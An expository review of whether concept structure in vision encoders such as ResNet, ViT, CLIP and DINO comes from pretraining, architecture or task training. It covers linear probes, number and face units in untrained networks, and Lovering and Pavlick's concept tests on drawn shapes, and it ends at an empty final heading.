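# Whether concept structure in vision encoders comes from pretraining or architecture

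## Concepts, encoders and the kinds of comparison

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding instead of the pixels, for example to classify the image or to find images with nearby embeddings. The embeddings of modern encoders contain a good deal of information about properties that images can share, such as colour, shape, position and the identity of the main object. A very simple readout can often recover each property separately, as though it were a reusable part of the embedding.

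Researchers have not settled where this organisation comes from. It may come from pretraining, the training on a large general dataset that the best-known encoders go through before they are put to a particular use. It may also come from the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, which designers choose before training and often with images in mind. To tell these apart, researchers compare pretrained encoders with two kinds of network that start from random weights (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts). An untrained network keeps its random weights, and researchers fit only a readout on top. A from-scratch network is trained only on the study's own task.

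### What an architecture fixes before training

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a new grid called a feature map. The network then sets the map's negative values to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Whatever the weights are, each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network combines nearby pixels before distant ones. Each filter also uses the same weights at every position, so a shape that moves across the image produces roughly the same responses in its new place.

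*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, now the standard example, in versions of up to 152 layers. Each block of two or three layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs F(x) + x, which makes very deep networks easier to train. At several points the filters move two pixels at a time, so the feature maps shrink and each later filter covers more of the picture. The network ends by averaging each feature map over all positions. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers, which serve as the embedding.

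*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so that an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, or token, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens then pass through attention layers that alternate with layers that process each token separately. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. Information can therefore pass from one corner of the image to the opposite corner in a single step. The final state of the class token serves as the embedding.

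The vision transformer has much less information about images built in than a convolutional network does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a convolutional network has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods built in. In their transformer, the attention layers are global and the position vectors initially hold no information about which patches are adjacent, so training has to supply nearly all the spatial relations. The division into patches still groups neighbouring pixels, but *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removes even that by making every pixel its own token. Some recent encoders instead build in more spatial structure. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) give each patch coordinates and adjust the attention between two patches according to their relative position. Untrained transformers from 2020 and 2025 therefore differ in their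 built-in spatial structure, and a result about "the architecture" applies to a particular design.

The work of Dosovitskiy and colleagues also raised an early form of the question of where useful structure comes from. When trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs, their transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or overtook the ResNets. More data made up for the transformers' weaker built-in assumptions, at least in classification accuracy.

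### Ways of pretraining an encoder

Supervised pretraining uses class labels. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets on the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, each with one of 1,000 labels. The last layer turns the embedding into a probability for each class, and training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct one. Afterwards, a user can discard the last layer and keep the rest as an encoder. No label directly describes position or size. Information about them reaches the embedding if it helps separate the classes or if training does not remove it.

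Contrastive pretraining trains a network to match related pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, an image encoder together with a text encoder, on 400 million images with accompanying text that they collected from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false combinations of image and text. Each batch held 32,768 pairs. Captions mention colours, materials, places and actions as well as objects, so they cover far more concepts than a list of 1,000 classes. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three vision transformers this way, all from random weights.

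Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, an encoder trained on the ImageNet photographs without their labels. The method takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph. Two networks of the same architecture, the student and the teacher, each turn a crop into a probability distribution over output dimensions with no assigned meaning. The student processes every crop, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student to lower the cross-entropy −Σ P<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>s</sub>, which brings its distribution P<sub>s</sub> closer to the teacher's P<sub>t</sub>. A crop of a dog's ear should then give the same output as a crop of most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both networks could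 satisfy the objective by producing the same output for every image, so the method makes two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpening keeps the distribution from going flat. The current version, trained by Siméoni and colleagues, is far larger, with 6.7 billion parameters and a curated set of 1,689 million images as the core of its training data.

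### Concepts, combinations and linear probes

A concept here is a property that images can share, such as "red" or "oval", with a known value for each test image. Researchers also use the word for a whole dimension, such as colour or shape, with red as one value of colour. A composite concept combines simpler ones. For example, Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made 18 classes of drawing by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge. One class is "fuzzy oval in a ring layout".

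In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) define a concept space as the set of all combinations of concept values. If there are k concepts with n values each, the space contains nᵏ combinations, which is a million for six concepts with ten values each. No training set covers such a space evenly, so an encoder is much more useful if what holds for familiar combinations also holds for new ones.

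Take two colours and two shapes. The training images show red circles, red squares and blue circles; blue squares are the held-out combination. Both "blue" and "square" are familiar, but never together. Now suppose an encoder gives embeddings of just two numbers and places the red circle at (0, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the blue circle at (1, 0). If it places the blue square at (1, 1), then the step from red to blue is the same for squares as for circles, and anyone could have predicted the fourth position from the other three. This is compositional structure in a simple form: the same change in a concept has the same effect on the embedding in different company. (The additive version of the property goes by the name of linear factorisation.)

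Researchers usually test for such structure with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression fitted on frozen embeddings. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) write the classifier as softmax(Wz + b), where z is the vector from the network, W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting changes W and b but not the encoder. In the example, a colour probe fitted on only the three familiar combinations can put its boundary halfway along the first coordinate and so classify the blue square at (1, 1) correctly.

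Another encoder might reserve a separate coordinate for each combination, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for the red circle, (0, 1, 0, 0) for the red square, and so on. A probe trained on all four combinations will read colour from these embeddings without error. If the blue square is left out of training, the probe has no data for setting its weight on the fourth coordinate and can only guess the blue square's colour. Because both encoders contain the colour information, ordinary probe accuracy cannot distinguish them, but accuracy on held-out combinations can.

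Probes measure how accessible information is, not how much there is. A layer can only rework what reaches it, so deeper layers hold no more information about the image than the pixels do. Yet Alain and Bengio found that in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the probe's classification error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear probe could read. However, a successful probe does not prove that the network relies on the concept, because the probe is trained separately with its own labels.

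### Datasets that render every combination

Photographs suit such tests poorly because concepts are correlated in them. Camels, for example, stand on sand more often than on ice. Researchers therefore use datasets that vary a few known factors and include every combination. Each dSprites image shows a simple flat shape, and Uselis and colleagues work with six concepts in this dataset: shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. 3D Shapes shows a single solid object in a plain room and varies the object's shape, size and colour, the floor and wall colours, and the viewing angle. MPI3D, which *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced, has over one million pictures of real objects and varies seven factors, including colour, shape, size and position. Two simulated versions of the same set-up let researchers compare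 rendered and real images.

PUG-Animal is the most photorealistic of the rendered sets. *PUG* (2023) uses a video-game engine to place 70 animals on 64 backgrounds in three sizes, with four surface textures and four camera angles, which makes 215,040 images. The same animal model appears on every background, so if an encoder supports recognition of an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background caused the failure. With photographs, one could not be sure of that, because the elephant would differ too.

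The dataset also shows that testing a model on a new value, such as an unseen background, differs from testing it on a new combination of values it has already seen. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds named the animals on the other 14 with 80% accuracy, compared with more than 99% on its training images. When the training images showed some of the animals on every background, the test became one of new combinations, and accuracy fell. The same change improved accuracy for textures once at least ten animals had appeared in all of them. Showing a few animals with every value therefore does not guarantee better transfer to the rest.

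### What each comparison isolates

A score on held-out combinations means little until there is something to compare it with, and different baselines remove different things.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a gap points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network against raw pixels | The images and the type of probe | Random layers come between image and probe | Architecture |
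| From-scratch network against untrained network | Architecture | Training on the study's own task | Task training |
| Pretrained encoder against untrained network | Architecture | Pretraining | Pretraining data and objective together |
| Pretrained encoder against from-scratch network | Architecture, if the study matches it | The kind of training | General against task-specific training |

Alain and Bengio compared probes on raw pixels with probes on an untrained small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers usually give the probe more numbers than the image had, and there are mathematical reasons to expect linear readouts to succeed on random features in general, so this result does not prove that convolution suits digits in particular.

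Asking whether structure comes from "pretraining or architecture" leaves out training on the task. Suppose a pretrained encoder and a network of the same design trained from scratch on the study's own drawings both reach 95% on held-out combinations, while an untrained network of that design reaches 50%. Training on the task then accounts for 45 of the from-scratch network's 95 points, and architecture alone accounts for at most the other 50. Pretraining on general images and training on the drawings would be two ways to reach the same result. Without the untrained network, pretraining would seem to add nothing, and researchers choosing only between pretraining and architecture would attribute the whole result to architecture.

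The comparisons also need matched architectures, which studies only partly provide. Lovering and Pavlick compare three pretrained encoders (an ImageNet ResNet, a CLIP ResNet and a CLIP transformer) with two networks trained from scratch, a ResNet and a network of four convolutional layers. The small network has no pretrained counterpart, so any gap between it and CLIP could come from size and design as well as training. Uselis and colleagues use one untrained transformer, a ViT-L/14, as the baseline for a broad set of CLIP, SigLIP (a later relative of CLIP) and DINO models, many of which have a different architecture.

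The effects of different parts of pretraining are also hard to separate. If a supervised ResNet and a CLIP ResNet differ, language may not be the reason, because CLIP also had about 300 times as many images, from different sources, and a different objective. The architecture differs slightly too, because Radford and colleagues replaced the ResNet's final averaging with an attention layer. Comparing the CLIP ResNet with the CLIP transformer isolates architecture better, since they share the same data and objective.

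Some experiments vary the objective but keep the same images. While designing CLIP, Radford and colleagues changed a network's task from predicting the words of a caption to matching captions with images, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes four times as efficiently. DINO and a supervised transformer can also learn from the same ImageNet photographs. Caron and colleagues report that, with a small ViT, a linear classifier on DINO's features reached 77.0% accuracy and the supervised network reached 79.8%. The supervised network's higher score is unsurprising because it had trained on the ImageNet labels. DINO did better at outlining objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, reports that masks taken from the attention weights overlapped the true object regions with a score of 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised transformer, where 100 is a perfect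 match. Caron and colleagues did not find such clear outlines in convolutional networks either, so the effect seems to need both the objective and the architecture.

Siméoni and colleagues instead kept the training method fixed and changed the images. Moving from raw web images to their curated mixture raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, while the score on iNaturalist, a test of recognising plant and animal species, rose from 70.1% to 87.0%. The choice of images can evidently matter much more for some kinds of concept than for others. However, all of these experiments measure recognition or segmentation, and none tests whether an encoder still represents a concept when it appears in a combination that was missing from training.

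## Number and face detectors in untrained convolutional networks

The best evidence that architecture alone can produce something like a concept comes from single units. A unit is the output of one filter at one position in a feature map. Several groups have shown images to convolutional networks with random weights and found units that respond most to a particular number of dots, or more to faces than to other objects. Most of these researchers study the brain and want to know whether animals could have such responses before any visual experience. Their experiments also matter for vision encoders, because neither pretraining nor task training can explain responses in an untrained network.

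### Units that respond to a number of dots

The work on number began in 2019, when Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder trained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs and then showed it simple images of between 1 and 30 dots. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the three sets of test images: dots of random size and spacing, dots with the same total area and density whatever their number, and objects of various shapes spread over an equal area. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images across the three sets.

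Nasr and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance on each unit's responses, comparing differences between group averages with variation within groups. A unit counted as number-selective if the number of dots had a significant effect on its response (p < 0.01) but neither the image set nor the interaction between set and number did. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) were number-selective.

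Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), tested whether number-selective units require training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they shuffled the weights of the filters within each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, and still found number-selective units. Shuffling destroys the patterns in the filters but keeps the trained network's collection of weight values, so some trace of training remains. Zhang and Wu, who meant to discredit the number units, ruled out this influence by giving the 2019 network entirely random weights, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. In this untrained network, 12.8% of units passed the same test, more than in the trained network.

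In its full study, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021), the KAIST group fitted a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, to the number units' responses and used it to judge which of two images had more dots. The classifier succeeded even when total area, dot size and density pointed to the wrong answer.

### How random weights can produce a preferred number

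A unit's preferred number is the one to which it responds most strongly. According to KAIST's account of the study, these preferences come from simpler units in earlier layers. Some of those units respond more strongly as the number of dots rises, and others less strongly. Each unit in a later layer adds up earlier responses with random weights, and some of the sums happen to peak at an intermediate number.

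The invented responses below are for one decreasing unit, D, and one increasing unit, I. The later unit computes a weighted sum of their responses, subtracts a constant and sets any negative result to zero.

| Response | 1 dot | 2 dots | 3 dots | 4 dots | 5 dots | Preferred number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| I | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | |
| D + I − 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
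| 3D + I − 11 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D + 3I − 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D − I | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Although these weights are untrained, different weights give different preferred numbers. The example depends on D and I levelling off, because the sum of two linear responses is also linear and is therefore always highest at one end.

The example also suggests that only a minority of units should prefer intermediate numbers. The response peaks in the middle only if both weights are positive. If the weights have opposite signs, it rises or falls across the whole range, and if both are negative, it dips in the middle. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, three out of four such units will respond most at one end of the range. Real units add up many more inputs, but *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports a similar bias. In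 an untrained network, the preferred numbers clustered at the extremes, and about a third of the selective units responded most to an image with no dots. After training on photographs of objects, without number labels, the same network had more units with peaks inside the range, and its responses were less variable. The training made the number units more like those in monkeys, where intermediate numbers are better represented.

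### Units that respond to faces

Faces are a harder test because they differ from other objects in the arrangement of their parts, not just in a quantity. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) drew AlexNet's weights at random from a normal distribution. They showed the network greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with brightness, contrast, size and position matched across the classes. A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to 200 faces was significantly higher than its response to every other class (P < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units tested).

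Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) in the last convolutional layer met the criterion. The share was 0.008% in the first layer, 0.047% in the second and 0.49% in the third, so combining responses over several layers seems to matter. Changing the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value made little difference.

To measure how strongly each unit distinguished faces from other images, Baek and colleagues calculated a face-selectivity index:

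FSI = (R<sub>face</sub> − R<sub>nonface</sub>) / √((σ²<sub>face</sub> + σ²<sub>nonface</sub>) / 2)

Here R is the average response to a group of images and σ² is the variance of the responses, so the index is the gap between the averages in units of the typical spread. The untrained units had index values similar to those of neurons in monkeys. One test found no significant difference between the units and the neurons, but a second test, which compared the whole distributions, did find one.

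The researchers then fitted a support vector machine to tell faces from other images, using 40 images of each kind that they had not used to choose the units. With 465 face units it performed about as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer, and better than with the same number of non-selective units. It also worked when the faces varied in size, position and angle, although they had not varied in these ways during fitting. But a classifier fitted to units selective for hands, horns, flowers and chairs detected faces about as well as one fitted to the face units. Many units in the layer evidently carry information about faces, and most of them are not face-selective.

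Faces are not special in these networks either. In the same analysis, 772 units were selective for horns, compared with 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for only 39. Classes whose images formed tight clusters in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). These classes were often objects with a simple layout, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Random filters seem to produce many coarse templates, and a class gets selective units if its members share a layout that matches one of them.

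### Chance and simpler image cues

Luck explains only a small part of the result for faces, although a search through tens of thousands of units will find some that look selective by chance. A unit with no real preference has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing the selectivity test in favor of faces, so chance would produce at most about 22 such units in the last layer, whereas Baek and colleagues found 250. The selected units also responded more to faces in four sets of images that the researchers had not used to find them.

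The evidence for number units is weaker. Zhang and Wu argued that 336 images were far too few for a network of that size. When they increased the number of images for each combination of number and stimulus set from 7 to 20, the share of selective units in the trained network fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and at 80 images it was zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. They concluded that the number units were a product of small samples.

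Their results better fit the explanation that the number units in these networks respond to number but also to other properties of the dots. If the units did not respond to number at all, about 1% should still pass by chance, however many images the researchers used. A fall to zero suggests that the units failed the other half of the criterion, which requires no detectable effect of the image set. With more images, the analysis can detect smaller effects, so a unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to dot size will eventually fail.

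That makes the choice of controls important. Keeping total area equal does not remove every simple cue, because many small dots have more edge than a few large ones. If the dots within each image are round and equal in size, and total area is fixed, the combined length of their outlines grows with the square root of their number, so four times as many dots have twice as much edge. A unit that only added up edges would still respond more to images with more dots.

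Baek and colleagues also tested simple cues by scrambling small patches of the faces and by making images that kept the texture of a face but not its layout. The face units responded much less to both than to intact faces, and no more than to other objects. They also responded less to upside-down faces. Local texture therefore cannot explain their selectivity, though a rough arrangement of light and dark areas still could. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a follow-up on AlexNet, reports object-selective units for a wider set of nine categories with similar controls.

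Even a truly selective unit may be a poor detector. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity in trained networks, including AlexNet. The most selective units missed many images of their supposed object, responded to many images of other things, or both. A unit's average responses to two categories can differ with high statistical significance even when its responses to individual images overlap a great deal.

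### What training does to the units

If random units were the foundation of later concepts, training should keep them and build on them. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, using a network with four main layers modelled on areas of the visual system. They started with a version pretrained on object recognition, identified its number units, and trained it to name the number of dots, from 1 to 9. Accuracy on new images rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 99.6%.

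Few of the original number units survived. In the last layer, only 2.9% of the selective units kept their preferred number, 17% switched to another number, and 80% were no longer selective. The second layer kept the most, at 17.2%. When Mistry and colleagues ablated (switched off) the surviving units in the last layer, accuracy did not fall, but it fell sharply when they kept only those units. The experiment shows that a network can become almost perfect at naming numbers without relying on the number units it had beforehand. It is not direct evidence about units in a random network, because this network had already learned to recognise objects. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* reaches a compatible conclusion by pruning, which here means keeping only the units most relevant to behaviour. It found that the number units were not critical to how the network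 as a whole represented number.

Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on photographs from 500 ImageNet classes with no recognisable faces, on the full ImageNet set, where faces appear but are unlabelled, and on ImageNet with an added face class. Training without faces made the face units less selective than in the untrained network, and a classifier fitted to them detected faces less well. Training on the full ImageNet set also made the units less selective. Training with the face class improved both selectivity and detection, although it reduced the number of face units. Architecture can therefore provide a weak face detector, but whether training strengthens it depends on the data and labels.

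### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

Other researchers compare whole layers with brain recordings, often by fitting a linear regression from a network's units to the recorded responses and testing it on new images. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner did this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), using recordings from monkeys and humans and dozens of wide networks with random weights. They varied the architecture and layer dimensions. The convolutional networks predicted brain responses best when pooling reduced the spatial size of the feature maps while the number of filters increased. The same changes helped other architectures much less. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the best untrained networks as "strikingly close" to classic pretrained models.

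As with probes on random layers, extra features alone can improve such predictions, but other designs gave weaker results, which suggests that convolution also contributes. An earlier workshop paper, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020), compared two versions of AlexNet and also attributed more of the similarity to architecture than to learned weights.

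Training matters more in other comparisons, at least those with the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to objects. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human brain scans for 62 images of objects. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than the untrained ones.

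Training may even reduce a network's match to V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found a higher correlation with human V1 for an untrained network than for a trained one, and the result held in all five repetitions of a control experiment. The study found no clear difference between the two networks in the inferior temporal cortex. But the untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network explained much of V1's response.

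Searching over architectures can raise the scores of random networks further. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional designs that matched brain data, and the resulting networks surpassed pretrained classifiers while their weights were still random. But the search used the brain data to choose the designs, so information that normally enters through the weights entered through the architecture instead.

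### From a selective unit to a reusable concept

A unit is selective for a property such as number if its average response changes with that property across the images tested. Selectivity does not guarantee a reusable concept, which must also carry over to held-out combinations of properties. For example, a unit that responds most to five red dots could pass a selectivity test on red dots and be useless for blue ones.

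Zhang and Wu trained a number network that had many selective units but transferred poorly to images unlike those in its training set. They trained the 2019 architecture on 9,600 dot images, and 68.4% of its units became number-selective. About 60% remained selective when tested with 100 images for each combination, making them far more robust than the units in the untrained network. Accuracy was 95.6% on new images of the same kind, but fell to 64.2% when the dots varied in size by 50% more than in training, with most of the errors on numbers above four.

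None of the experiments tested an untrained network on held-out combinations of two concepts, such as the kind of object and its colour. The closest result came from the face classifier of Baek and colleagues, which transferred to new sizes, positions and angles. But each test used new values of only one property, and the classifier only had to detect whether a face was present. Convolution also provides much of the transfer across positions by design.

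## Four tests of concepts on drawn shapes, pretrained against trained from scratch

In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick used their 18 classes of drawings to test whether supervised encoders, contrastive encoders and networks trained from scratch represent concepts as separate, reusable parts.

### Fodor's criteria for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick took their standard from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thoughts consist of symbols. In a 1998 book, Fodor set out five conditions for concepts:

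- They are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, so "grey car" inherits its content from "grey" and "car".
- People learn many of them.
- Different people can have the same ones.

Lovering and Pavlick left out the condition on learning, because few people doubt that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests. The running example here is "dax", their invented name for drawings of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout.

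| Test | Fodor's condition | What a network should do with a dax |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Concepts apply to things in the world, and people share them | Name it correctly whatever its other visual details |
| Reuse | Concepts are constituents of one another | Represent "horizontal" in the same way as in other classes |
| Modularity | Concepts are constituents of one another | Keep "oval" and "clean" readable after the removal of layout |
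| Causal use | Concepts act as causes | Confuse it with clean ovals in other layouts after the removal of layout |

Lovering and Pavlick consider the tests necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria. A dax is clean, oval and horizontal, and the order of these properties doesn't matter. The tests do not cover combinations whose meaning depends on order, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

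### Eighteen classes and five encoders

Each drawing has a horizontal, vertical or ring layout, contains rectangles, ovals or polygons, and has clean or fuzzy edges. Each of the 18 combinations is a class with an invented name and 1,000 training drawings. The names do not reveal how the classes are related, such as that "dax" shares its ovals with "slup" and its horizontal layout with "blick".

Lovering and Pavlick froze the weights of the three pretrained encoders (the ImageNet ResNet and the two versions of CLIP). They trained the from-scratch ResNet and the small convolutional network to name the 18 classes.

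On top of each encoder they fitted a linear class readout, which named the 18 classes, and linear concept probes, which identified the layout, the shape or the type of edge. Whether a network passes therefore depends on these classifiers as well as on its embedding.

### Grounding by minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two images that differ in only one concept. To make these pairs, Lovering and Pavlick sampled 1,000 sets of background details, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and drew each set in all 18 combinations. A dax and a blick from the same set differ only in that the blick has rectangles where the dax has ovals. A network passes the grounding test if its class readout labels these drawings correctly.

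The networks scored about 98%. But when 150 online participants saw three examples of each class, their majority answer matched the intended label only 63% of the time. Participants often confused clean and fuzzy edges.

In a harder version, each class had its own colour, used in most or all of its training drawings. The test drawings broke this link, for example by showing all 18 classes in red. A readout that relied only on colour would then give the same answer for every drawing and score 1/18, or 5.6%.

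When 99% of the training drawings had their class's colour, only about 10 of the 1,000 daxes showed that colour did not define the class. The pretrained encoders still scored 75% on the test drawings. When all the training drawings had their class's colour, colour predicted the class just as well as layout, shape and edge did, but the pretrained encoders still classified by layout, shape and edge about half the time. The networks trained from scratch did worse. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that pretraining had given the encoders a preference for shape (short here for layout, shape and edge) over colour.

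They also point out that a lower score does not rule out symbolic concepts, because a simple statistical classifier that works with explicit symbols could also make more mistakes after training on such misleading data.

### Reusing a probe on unseen classes

The second test checks whether an encoder represents a concept such as "horizontal" the same way when a drawing's other properties change. Lovering and Pavlick fitted a layout probe on a "slice", a group of classes that differ only in layout. One slice contains dax, slup and surp, which are all clean ovals. They then tested the probe on classes it was not fitted on, such as clean rectangles in the same three layouts.

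After training on a single slice, the probes averaged about 75% accuracy on unseen classes, where chance is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for edges. They did better after training on all slices but one, which for layout means training on 15 classes and holding out three. A probe trained only on ovals can use any feature that separates the three layouts of ovals, including features that don't work for rectangles. More varied examples help it learn features that separate the layouts across shapes.

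The pretrained encoders had no clear advantage, but the test was not equally demanding for both groups. The "unseen" combinations were new to the probes but not to the from-scratch networks, which had already trained on all 18 classes with labels.

The networks could have named all 18 classes using a separate coordinate for each and still failed this test, so their success indicates that they represented layout in a more general way. The study included no untrained network, so it cannot show whether task training created this common representation or the random layers already supplied it.

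### Removing a concept from an embedding

The other two tests require ablation, in this case the removal of a concept from the embedding. Lovering and Pavlick used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from representations of text. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the embeddings.
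2. Remove the part of each embedding that the classifier uses.
3. Fit a new classifier on what remains, and remove the part that it uses.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier can do better than always guessing the most common value.

For a classifier with a single weight vector w, the second step replaces an embedding x with

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Suppose w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x = 10 and w · w = 25, so x′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The product w · x′ is zero, as it is for every other embedding after this step, so the classifier can no longer distinguish them. The vectors for which this product is zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

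Removal must be repeated because several directions can carry information about the same concept. In word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues needed 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

Lovering and Pavlick, however, report their main results after a single round because the first round removes the most prominent direction. Other directions may still carry the concept.

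### Modularity after ablation

If layout is a separate part of the embedding, removing it from a dax should reduce the layout probe to chance and leave the shape and edge probes working. Lovering and Pavlick set the pass mark for the remaining concepts at 75%, which they admit is arbitrary. (Whether a network's weights divide into parts in the same way is a separate question.)

All five encoders largely passed. Results varied more when the probes and the ablation used a single slice. In that setting, removing "horizontal" from a dax sometimes also damaged the representation of "oval".

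Low accuracy on the removed concept is limited evidence that the ablation erased it. The projection disables the classifier that chose the direction, so a similar probe is likely to fail too, even if other directions still carry the concept. After ablation, the layout probe on the CLIP transformer scored far below chance, which is about a third on balanced classes. A probe whose answers were unrelated to layout should score near chance, so this result suggests that layout still affected the answers and that the ablation disrupted the information without erasing it.

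### Causal use of the concepts

The last test applies the same ablation and measures the effect on the class readout. Without layout, the readout should still identify a dax as clean ovals, but its choice among dax, slup and surp should be at chance. It should still distinguish a dax from a blick, because the shape information is still there.

Every encoder failed because the readout still chose classes with the correct layout far more often than chance, for both seen and unseen classes. Further rounds of projection did not help because they lowered accuracy for all the concepts, including those that were supposed to remain.

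Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "horizontal", "oval" and the combination "horizontal oval" as three separate concepts. The readout might then use only the combination. But redundancy could also explain the result after one round. If several directions carry layout, the ablation can remove the one that the probe uses while the class readout uses another. Repeated projection is meant to solve this problem.

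Further rounds damaged every concept, which redundancy alone does not explain. The directions for layout may overlap with those for shape and edge, or the method itself may cause the damage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shrinks the embedding, so enough rounds reduce it to zero. It proposes replacing the linear classifier with a neural network and using the network's gradients to decide what to remove, which can also remove non-linear information.

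Repeated projection may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of nullspace projection with one projection based on class averages. The single projection was about as good at hiding gender from linear classifiers, and it changed fewer of the relationships between other words. A targeted projection like this would be a fairer test of causal use on the drawings. Lovering and Pavlick expected that other ablation methods might change their result.

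### Simple and composite concepts across layers

Lovering and Pavlick also looked for an explanation in the earlier layers. A network might first detect "oval" and "horizontal", then combine them into "dax" and pass only the combination to the readout. To check this, they fitted concept probes and a new class readout at each layer.

Overall accuracy fitted the idea. The simple concepts became readable before the classes did, and for most encoders the class readout was about as accurate as the combined predictions of the three probes. For example, if the probes were correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be correct for about 50% of the drawings. The class readout often did slightly better than the combined probes, especially in the from-scratch networks.

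The errors on individual drawings fit less well. If the shape probe misclassifies a dax's ovals as rectangles, the class readout at that layer should predict "blick". Lovering and Pavlick measured this agreement with normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated predictions to 1 for perfectly related ones. Agreement was low until the final layer in most encoders, though the CLIP transformer may be an exception.

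They considered the result inconclusive, because two classifiers that cannot tell ovals from rectangles will often disagree by chance. Another limitation is that they averaged each layer's responses over its channels, the separate feature maps in a convolutional network. This keeps the position of a response but loses which filter produced it, so early layers may have held more information than the probes could detect.

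### What equal scores say about pretraining

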